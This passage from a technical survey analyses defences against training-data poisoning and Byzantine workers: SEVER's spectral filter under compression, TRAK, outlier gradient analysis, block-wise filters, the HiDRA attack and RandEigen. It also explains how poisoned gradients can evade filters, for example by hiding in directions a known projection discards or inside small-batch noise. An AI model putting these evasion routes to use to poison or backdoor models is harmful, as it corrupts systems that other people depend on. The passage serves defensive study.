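|---|---|---|
| no compression | none | $7.8\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| 30 | 1.09 times | $8.1\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| 1,000 | 1.5 times | $9.5\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
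| 1,000,000 (isotropic) | 16.6 times | $62\,\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

Compression therefore weakens the bound very little if the effective rank is well below $k$. If the gradients are isotropic, the bound grows with $\sqrt{d/k}$ and is no longer dimension-free. One of the middle rows may be realistic for trained networks.

The calculation also requires SEVER to make its final check with a new projection, independent of the filter's choices. Those choices depend on the projection the filter used, so the remaining examples may have a shift that this projection happens to shorten. Compression doesn't reduce the amount of data the theorem needs, because the theorem's conditions still concern the full gradients.

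### If the adversary knows the projection

The guarantee no longer holds if the adversary knows $P$ when it corrupts the data. For example, if a model has two parameters and the projection replaces each gradient with its first entry minus its second, bad gradients of $(50, 50)$ and $(5{,}000,\ 5{,}000)$ both become zero. With a million parameters and $k = 4{,}096$, the projection maps at least 995,904 independent directions to zero. Bad gradients can shift the average along these directions without changing any compressed vector.

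The remedy is to draw $P$ after the dataset is final, so that the adversary cannot know it in advance. SEVER's proof already makes the same kind of assumption about the filter's random thresholds. But the assumption would be easy to violate by accident, for example by using a fixed random seed in public code.

In practice, the adversary would also have to find training examples whose gradients at the end of training point in one of the hidden directions. Such examples may be hard to find for a deep network, but SEVER's theorem allows the bad gradients to be anything.

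### Tracing outputs back to training data

Researchers already compress gradients in this way for data attribution, which asks which training examples are responsible for a particular output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate a network near its final parameters by a linear model whose inputs are projected gradients. The score of training example $i$ for an output on input $z$ is

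$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to example $i$'s label.

These are gradients of the network's output rather than its loss, so they don't have to vanish when the network fits an example. The factor $1-p_i$ does vanish, but TRAK averages it over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and some of those networks may not have been trained on that example.

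Park and colleagues tested the scores by training networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the outputs, where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached 0.27 after 20 minutes of computation, compared with 0.04 for influence functions after 20,000 minutes. On a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK reached 0.42 and influence functions 0.11. TRAK's predictions are much better than those of influence functions, but still far from exact.

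In Park and colleagues' other tests, increasing $k$ improved the scores up to a point, then made them worse. They suggest that a smaller $k$ acts as a form of regularisation. Replacing the projected gradients with activations from the last hidden layer lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10. Gradients therefore contain useful information that these activations lack, although activations are better for finding backdoor examples that the network has already fitted.

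Removing the matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ lowered the correlation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 from 0.50 to 0.06. The matrix has an effect similar to whitening, but with the ordinary covariance instead of a robust one. A large poisoned group would increase the variance in its own direction and so probably lower its own scores, much as in SPECTRE's test with ordinary whitening.

Later work uses the same compression. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which compares how training data affects small and large models, uses TRAK's projected gradients. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) projects each example's gradient in image-generating diffusion models to 25,472 numbers. Storing these gradients for 60,000 examples would take about 6 GB.

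Attribution can't simply replace SEVER's filter, because attribution needs an output to explain. If a user has already seen a backdoored model misbehave, attribution scores may help find the training examples responsible. Before then, the user doesn't know which triggered input to investigate.

### Unusual gradients without a query

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, look for harmful training examples without starting from a particular output. They begin with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing example $j$ as

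$$-\Big(\sum_{z} \nabla \ell(z)\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_j).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the sum runs over the training or validation data, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Only the last factor differs between training examples. Since most examples help the model, Chhabra and colleagues hypothesise that the harmful ones have outlying gradients, so an outlier detector can find them without computing $H$.

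The argument has a gap. The formula multiplies each gradient by the same fixed vector, so if one gradient is harmful, its opposite is helpful. Both can be equally far from the other gradients, and an outlier detector that uses only this distance can't distinguish them. The method therefore depends on how well the hypothesis holds in practice.

Chhabra and colleagues tested three detectors on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that contain human labelling mistakes, removing 5% of the training data each time. Two detectors use only the length of the gradient, measured in different ways. The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images after retraining.

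| Method | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 89.2 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 90.1 | 83.7 | 60.9 |
| Gradient length (sum of absolute values) | 90.7 | 84.2 | 60.3 |
| Gradient length (Euclidean) | 90.3 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Isolation forest | 90.2 | 83.7 | 61.0 |

The gains are mostly small. The two simple length rules did about as well as the isolation forest, so these tests give little reason to look at the gradients' directions. But the errors in these tests were human mistakes, not a coordinated attack like the one Diakonikolas and colleagues used to defeat removal by gradient length.

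A small artificial dataset shows why it's important to test the retrained model as well as the detector. Of its 250 training points, 20 were mislabelled. The two length rules classified 98% of the points correctly as clean or mislabelled, but retraining on the data they kept lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. The isolation forest classified 96% correctly, but retraining on the data it kept raised test accuracy to 96%. Most of the competing methods had a detection accuracy of 82%, which is worse than the 92% for flagging nothing.

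### Results on language models

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on four text classification datasets after flipping 20% of the labels at random. For each method, they kept the 70% of examples it ranked highest. Outlier gradient analysis gave the best test results on three datasets and tied with another method on the fourth. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, so the gradients had few entries.

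For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they report perfect scores, but on the different task of matching new prompts to their type. The training set contained 900 prompts of ten types, such as particular kinds of arithmetic problem, and the researchers fitted a separate isolation forest to the gradients of each type. The result shows that gradients contain a lot of information about what a prompt asks for, but it doesn't test whether the method can find harmful examples when nobody has labelled the groups in advance.

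These experiments, like the BERT test of Park and colleagues, used fine-tuning data. For pretraining, compression would at least solve the storage problem. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if the clean ones were as long as the poisoned ones. The full gradients of the 13-billion-parameter model would take 8 million TB, but compressing them to 4,096 numbers per document would reduce that to about 2.5 TB. Computing the gradients once would still take roughly as much computation as training the model.

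However, compression would make the 250 poisoned documents in that dataset even harder to detect. With an effective rank of 1,000, it would raise the distance at which their gradients exceed SEVER's threshold from about $2{,}700\sigma$ to about $4{,}100\sigma$.

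## Can the filter run on small batches or on blocks of parameters?

SEVER filters the full gradients of the whole dataset. Filtering one small training batch or one block of parameters at a time would take less computation and fit easily into ordinary training. But the filter works by detecting that many gradients pull in one direction across all the parameters, and a single batch or block contains only part of that pattern.

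### Filtering one batch at a time

If 5% of the examples are bad and training uses random batches of 128, a batch contains 6.4 bad examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A filter that removes a fixed number of examples from each batch, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, will therefore often leave some bad ones behind.

SEVER's variance threshold avoids this problem, because it doesn't fix the number of examples to remove. But it suffers much more from sampling noise. With a million parameters and isotropic gradients, the largest variance in a completely clean batch is about

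$$\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{10^6/128}\right)^2 \approx 8{,}000\,\sigma^2,$$

so a filter with a threshold of $12\sigma^2$ would remove nearly everything. A higher threshold doesn't solve this, for the same reason as with the full dataset. An attack can now hide by adding up to about $88\sigma^2$ to the variance in its own direction, which with 5% corruption shifts the batch average by about $2.1\sigma$. If the filter could see all 60,000 examples at once, the largest shift that could hide in this way would be $0.45\sigma$.

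The noise in the batch average totals about $88\sigma$, much more than the attack's hidden shift of $2.1\sigma$. But the noise is spread over a million directions and changes at every step, and in the direction of the attack it is only about $0.09\sigma$. The shift points the same way in every batch, so it steers training.

A low effective rank reduces the number of examples needed. At 5% corruption, the average condition needs about 600 examples for an effective rank of 30 and 20,000 for an effective rank of 1,000. A batch of 128 is too small in both cases, but a batch of 1,024 would be enough for an effective rank of 30.

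### What the filter forgets between steps

A filter that starts afresh at each step gives every bad example another chance to get through in the next epoch. It also loses the running count of removed examples, and SEVER's proof depends on that count. SEVER gives the user a list of removed examples to inspect and a final check on all the remaining data, but a per-batch filter provides neither.

Adding up each example's outlier scores over many epochs requires storing only one number per example, and would help against attacks that the filter can sometimes detect. It does little against the hidden shift described above, because the top singular vector of each batch is almost orthogonal to the attack, so the scores contain hardly any information about it. To detect this shift, the filter would have to pool the gradients themselves over many batches. The streaming estimators do this for data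 from a fixed distribution, but during training the gradients change as the parameters do.

### Filtering machines instead of examples

Most research on filtering at every step concerns distributed training, in which many machines, called workers, each compute a gradient on their own data and send it to a central server. In federated learning, the workers may be phones or hospitals that keep their data private. The server combines the gradients with a robust aggregator, a rule that limits the influence of a corrupted minority of workers. Researchers call the corrupted workers Byzantine.

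The estimators are the same as before, but $\varepsilon$ is now the corrupted fraction of *workers*, not of examples. Suppose 100 workers hold equal shares of a dataset in which 5% of the examples are bad, and the bad gradients all lie $40\sigma$ from the mean in one direction. If five workers hold all the bad examples, their averages are $40\sigma$ away from the others and easy to spot. If the bad examples are spread evenly across the workers, all 100 averages shift by $2\sigma$ in that direction. No worker is then an outlier, so the aggregator passes the whole shift on to the model.

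A corrupted worker can also send any vector, whereas a poisoned example can only contribute a gradient that the network computes from it. But the server can usually identify which worker sent each vector, so it can exclude a suspicious worker permanently or average each worker's gradients over several steps to reduce noise.

The way a paper measures disagreement between honest workers matters too. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) requires a robust aggregator to have an expected squared error of at most $c\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the corrupted fraction of workers, $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ limits how far apart the honest vectors are. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound, but $\rho$ can grow with it. Two isotropic gradients with a million entries typically lie about $1{,}400\sigma$ apart, although their standard deviation in any one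 direction is only $\sigma$.

### Random subsets of coordinates

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed a spectral filter for federated learning called Divide-and-Conquer. At each step, it picks a random subset of the coordinates and computes SEVER's outlier scores for the workers' gradients on those coordinates. It removes a fixed number of workers with the highest scores and averages the full gradients of the rest. It can also repeat the filtering with several subsets and keep only the workers that pass every time.

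Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested Divide-and-Conquer with one subset of 10,000 coordinates and 20% malicious workers who knew all the honest gradients. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points under the best earlier aggregator and by 6.1 points under Divide-and-Conquer. The 6.1-point drop came from an attack they designed specifically against their own method, which makes this test more demanding than most.

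Their guarantee uses the same separation condition as spectral signatures. At 20% corruption, it requires the honest and malicious means to be about $5.5\sigma$ apart. The filter uses only the chosen coordinates, so the means must be that far apart on those coordinates alone. If the difference between the means is spread evenly over a million coordinates, a subset of 10,000 contains only a tenth of its length, so the means of the full gradients would have to be about $55\sigma$ apart.

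An attack on just a few coordinates is worse, because the filter will usually miss it completely. A subset of 10,000 parameters out of a million leaves out any given one in 99% of steps. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe earlier work in which a very large value in a single coordinate was enough to prevent convergence. Using about 230 subsets would give each parameter a 90% chance of appearing in at least one, but each subset removes a fixed number of workers, so hardly any workers might be left.

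In many federated systems, the server picks only some of the workers at each step, which has the same effect as using small batches. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran some tests with 10 of 50 workers picked at each step. If 10 of the 50 are malicious, they make up at least half of the sample in about one step in 55, and no aggregator can be reliable in those steps. On average, though, the attacks did less damage in this setting, because many samples contained few malicious workers.

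### Geometric medians on part of the gradient

Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent*, also use a subset of the coordinates, but their method is more likely to select coordinates with larger gradients across the batch. It takes the geometric median of the gradients on this block, which was 10% of the parameters in their tests, and updates only those parameters. It stores the average of everything it left out and adds this to every gradient at the next step, so that no part of the gradient is permanently lost.

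They trained a network with 1.16 million parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. When 40% of the gradients contained large random noise, the method reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the full geometric median and 41.0% for the coordinate-wise median. It was also up to three times as fast as the full geometric median. They had similar success with an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10. However, the corruption was fairly crude, consisting of noise, reversed gradients and simple changes to images and labels.

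The stored average seems to be a serious weakness, because it includes the corrupted gradients. Suppose nine workers send zeros and one sends 1,000 in each of ten coordinates. The method picks one coordinate, where the median is correctly zero, and stores the average of 100 for each of the other nine coordinates. At the next step, it adds this 100 to every worker's gradient in those coordinates, so the median there also becomes 100, the same value that ordinary averaging would have given one step earlier.

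Acharya and colleagues claim that the method tolerates any corrupted fraction below one half, but their bound on the stored average relies on a limit that applies only to clean gradients. The tests may not have exposed the problem because most of the gradient lay in the chosen coordinates. In their test on clean data, the part outside those coordinates shrank towards zero as the large network trained.

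Their convergence theorem also gives a weaker bound than its own assumption does. It assumes that the expected squared length of a clean gradient is at most some number $S^2$ at every parameter setting, so the average clean gradient has squared length at most $S^2$ everywhere, even before training. With its constants written out, the theorem's bound on the same quantity is more than $2{,}304\,S^2$.

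### Separate filters for blocks of parameters

The server can divide all the coordinates into blocks, run a separate spectral filter on each block and join the results. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes this as the usual way to make spectral filters practical for neural networks, with blocks of about 1,000 parameters.

The error in the joined vector is easy to calculate. The blocks are orthogonal, so if the errors in $b$ blocks have lengths $e_1, \dots, e_b$, the total error is

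$$\sqrt{e_1^2 + \dots + e_b^2},$$

which is $\sqrt b\,e$ if every block has an error of $e$. A million parameters in blocks of 1,000 give $b = 1{,}000$, so the total can be about 32 times the bound for a single filter. With a fixed block size, $\sqrt b$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the guarantee is no longer dimension-free.

The earlier example with 10,000 dimensions shows how this happens. There, the 2% of bad points at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ raised the variance in their direction from 1 to 197. Now divide the coordinates into 100 blocks of 100. Within a block, the bad points are only 10 from the clean mean instead of 100, and the largest variance is

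$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 10^2 = 2.94.$$

This is well below the filter's threshold of 9, so none of the 100 filters removes anything. Each block's mean is off by 0.2, so the full mean is off by $0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$, the same as with no filter.

The loss can be smaller if most of the gradients' variance lies in a few directions and each block's threshold matches its own variance. The blocks' largest variances then sum to at most $r\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the effective rank of the whole gradient, so the total error is at most about $\sqrt r$ times the single bound. For an effective rank of 30, this is a factor of 5.5 instead of 32. But the implementation that Choudhary and colleagues studied uses the same threshold for every block, so it loses this advantage.

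### An attack on block-wise filters

Choudhary and colleagues built an attack called HiDRA to exploit this weakness. The malicious workers keep their vectors within the variance that the filter tolerates in each block, so the filter removes none of them. On a single block, the attack's error matches the theoretical $\sqrt\varepsilon$ upper bound up to a constant, so the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. Over many blocks, the measured error grew with $\sqrt d$, almost exactly as predicted.

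They tested the attack on image networks with 320,000 and 1.7 million parameters, trained by 100 workers of which 20 were malicious. Accuracy fell from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks had little effect. When the malicious workers had to estimate the honest gradients from their own data, the drops were 86, 65 and 26 points.

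These corruption rates are high, but on Fashion-MNIST accuracy fell by 74 points even when only 5% of workers were malicious. The attack isn't meant to be stealthy, and Choudhary and colleagues say a defence designed for it could detect it.

They also argue that robust aggregation can't be much easier than finding the direction of largest variance, which takes time of order $d^3$ when done exactly from the covariance matrix. They prove that for certain inputs, any strong robust aggregator would also reveal this direction with little extra work.

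But finding the direction is easy when there are few workers, because the server can use a table of inner products, as SEVER can. For 100 workers and 320,000 parameters, computing the table takes about $n^2 d = 3.2$ billion multiplications, roughly ten million times fewer than $d^3$. The filter can then run all its rounds on this table, which has 10,000 entries. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that approximate methods need only about $n^2d$ time. The server in their experiments could therefore have filtered without blocks, so HiDRA is a convincing attack on the block-wise shortcut but not on spectral filtering itself.

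### Filtering the whole vector in near-linear time

Two of the same researchers later helped to develop RandEigen, an aggregator that doesn't use blocks (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*).

1. Compress every worker's vector with one random projection, to about $100\ln d$ numbers. This is about 1,250 for 262,000 parameters.
2. Find the direction of largest variance among the compressed vectors by power iteration.
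3. Remove each worker with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean in that direction. The farthest worker always goes.
4. Repeat until the largest variance stops changing, or until the filter reaches a limit on the number of rounds or removals.
5. Average the original, uncompressed vectors of the remaining workers.

The running time is nearly proportional to $nd$, the size of the input. The filter has no variance threshold, so the user needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$ but not of $\sigma$. But without a threshold, the filter can't detect when the variance is already normal, so it removes some honest workers even when there is no attack. In the tests, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

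Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first aggregator of its kind to run in near-linear time. The estimators of Cheng and colleagues and the quantum entropy scoring method had already achieved this in theory, so the claim is better read as being about practical use. Lee and colleagues found RandEigen 15 times as fast as the older filter in 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times as fast in about 9,000. But they compared it with a filter that computes the full covariance matrix, rather than one that uses the much smaller table of inner products.

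They tested HiDRA on image networks with about 262,000 parameters, using 100 workers, and on BERT, which has about 134 million parameters, using 20 workers. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews are positive. The table shows percentage accuracy with and without HiDRA. In the last three columns, 20% of the workers are malicious.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, HiDRA | Block-wise filter, HiDRA | RandEigen, HiDRA |
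|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 94.5 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |

The block-wise filter did no better than no defence, while RandEigen stopped the attack almost completely. RandEigen also worked in two tests of ordinary centralised training on MNIST with less than 5% poisoned data. A targeted gradient-matching attack succeeded 87% of the time without RandEigen and 4.2% with it.

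So RandEigen overcomes the block problem, because the attack's effects on different parts of the network add up in a single direction, where the filter can detect them. Compression does little harm, since 100 vectors span at most 100 dimensions and projecting them to 1,250 dimensions roughly preserves them. But HiDRA was designed for block-wise filters with a fixed threshold, and Lee and colleagues say that it overfits to that threshold. They did not test an attack designed for RandEigen, so we can't tell from these results how well RandEigen would withstand an adversary who adapts to it.

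### A dimension-free bound can still be large

The guarantee for RandEigen is much weaker than the experiments suggest. Lee and colleagues prove that, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/12, the expected error of the filter without compression is at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)$$

times the honest vectors' largest standard deviation in any direction. They then argue that compression changes little. The bound doesn't depend on $d$, but it *grows* as the corruption shrinks. The factor is 116 at $\varepsilon = 1/12$ and about 900 at 1%, where the bound for SEVER is 0.82. The authors call it near-optimal because they treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant.

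Choudhary and colleagues give error bounds of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ for simple aggregators such as the coordinate-wise median. At 1% corruption and 262,000 parameters, this is about 51, ignoring constants. The new bound is the smaller of the two only above roughly 80 million parameters. The filter probably performs far better than its bound, and a better proof might show this.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the mean and variance of the honest vectors are stable under the removal of a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of them. With the constants they chose, any set of vectors satisfies this assumption, so only the size of the honest variance matters. At $\varepsilon = 1/12$, for example, removing 5/12 of a set can move its mean by at most 0.85 times its largest standard deviation, and they allow it to move by 4.5 times that standard deviation.

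With few workers, the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients along any direction can be very large. If honest gradients are isotropic with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest value measured from a sample is about $52\sigma$ for 100 gradients in 262,000 dimensions, and about $2{,}600\sigma$ for 20 workers and 134 million parameters. This is the same sampling noise that hides attacks in small batches, and finding the top direction faster doesn't reduce it. The noise would be lower if the gradients had low effective rank or if each worker averaged more examples.

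Differences between the workers' data also add to the variance, and the filter may remove a hospital with unusual patients just as it may remove rare examples. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that every attack they tested did more damage as the data became more uneven. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, they claim a substantial advantage for Divide-and-Conquer only when the adversary didn't know the honest gradients.

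Even an accurate average at every step wouldn't prevent every poisoning attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might reach its goal without moving any single update very far, and they leave such attacks to future work.
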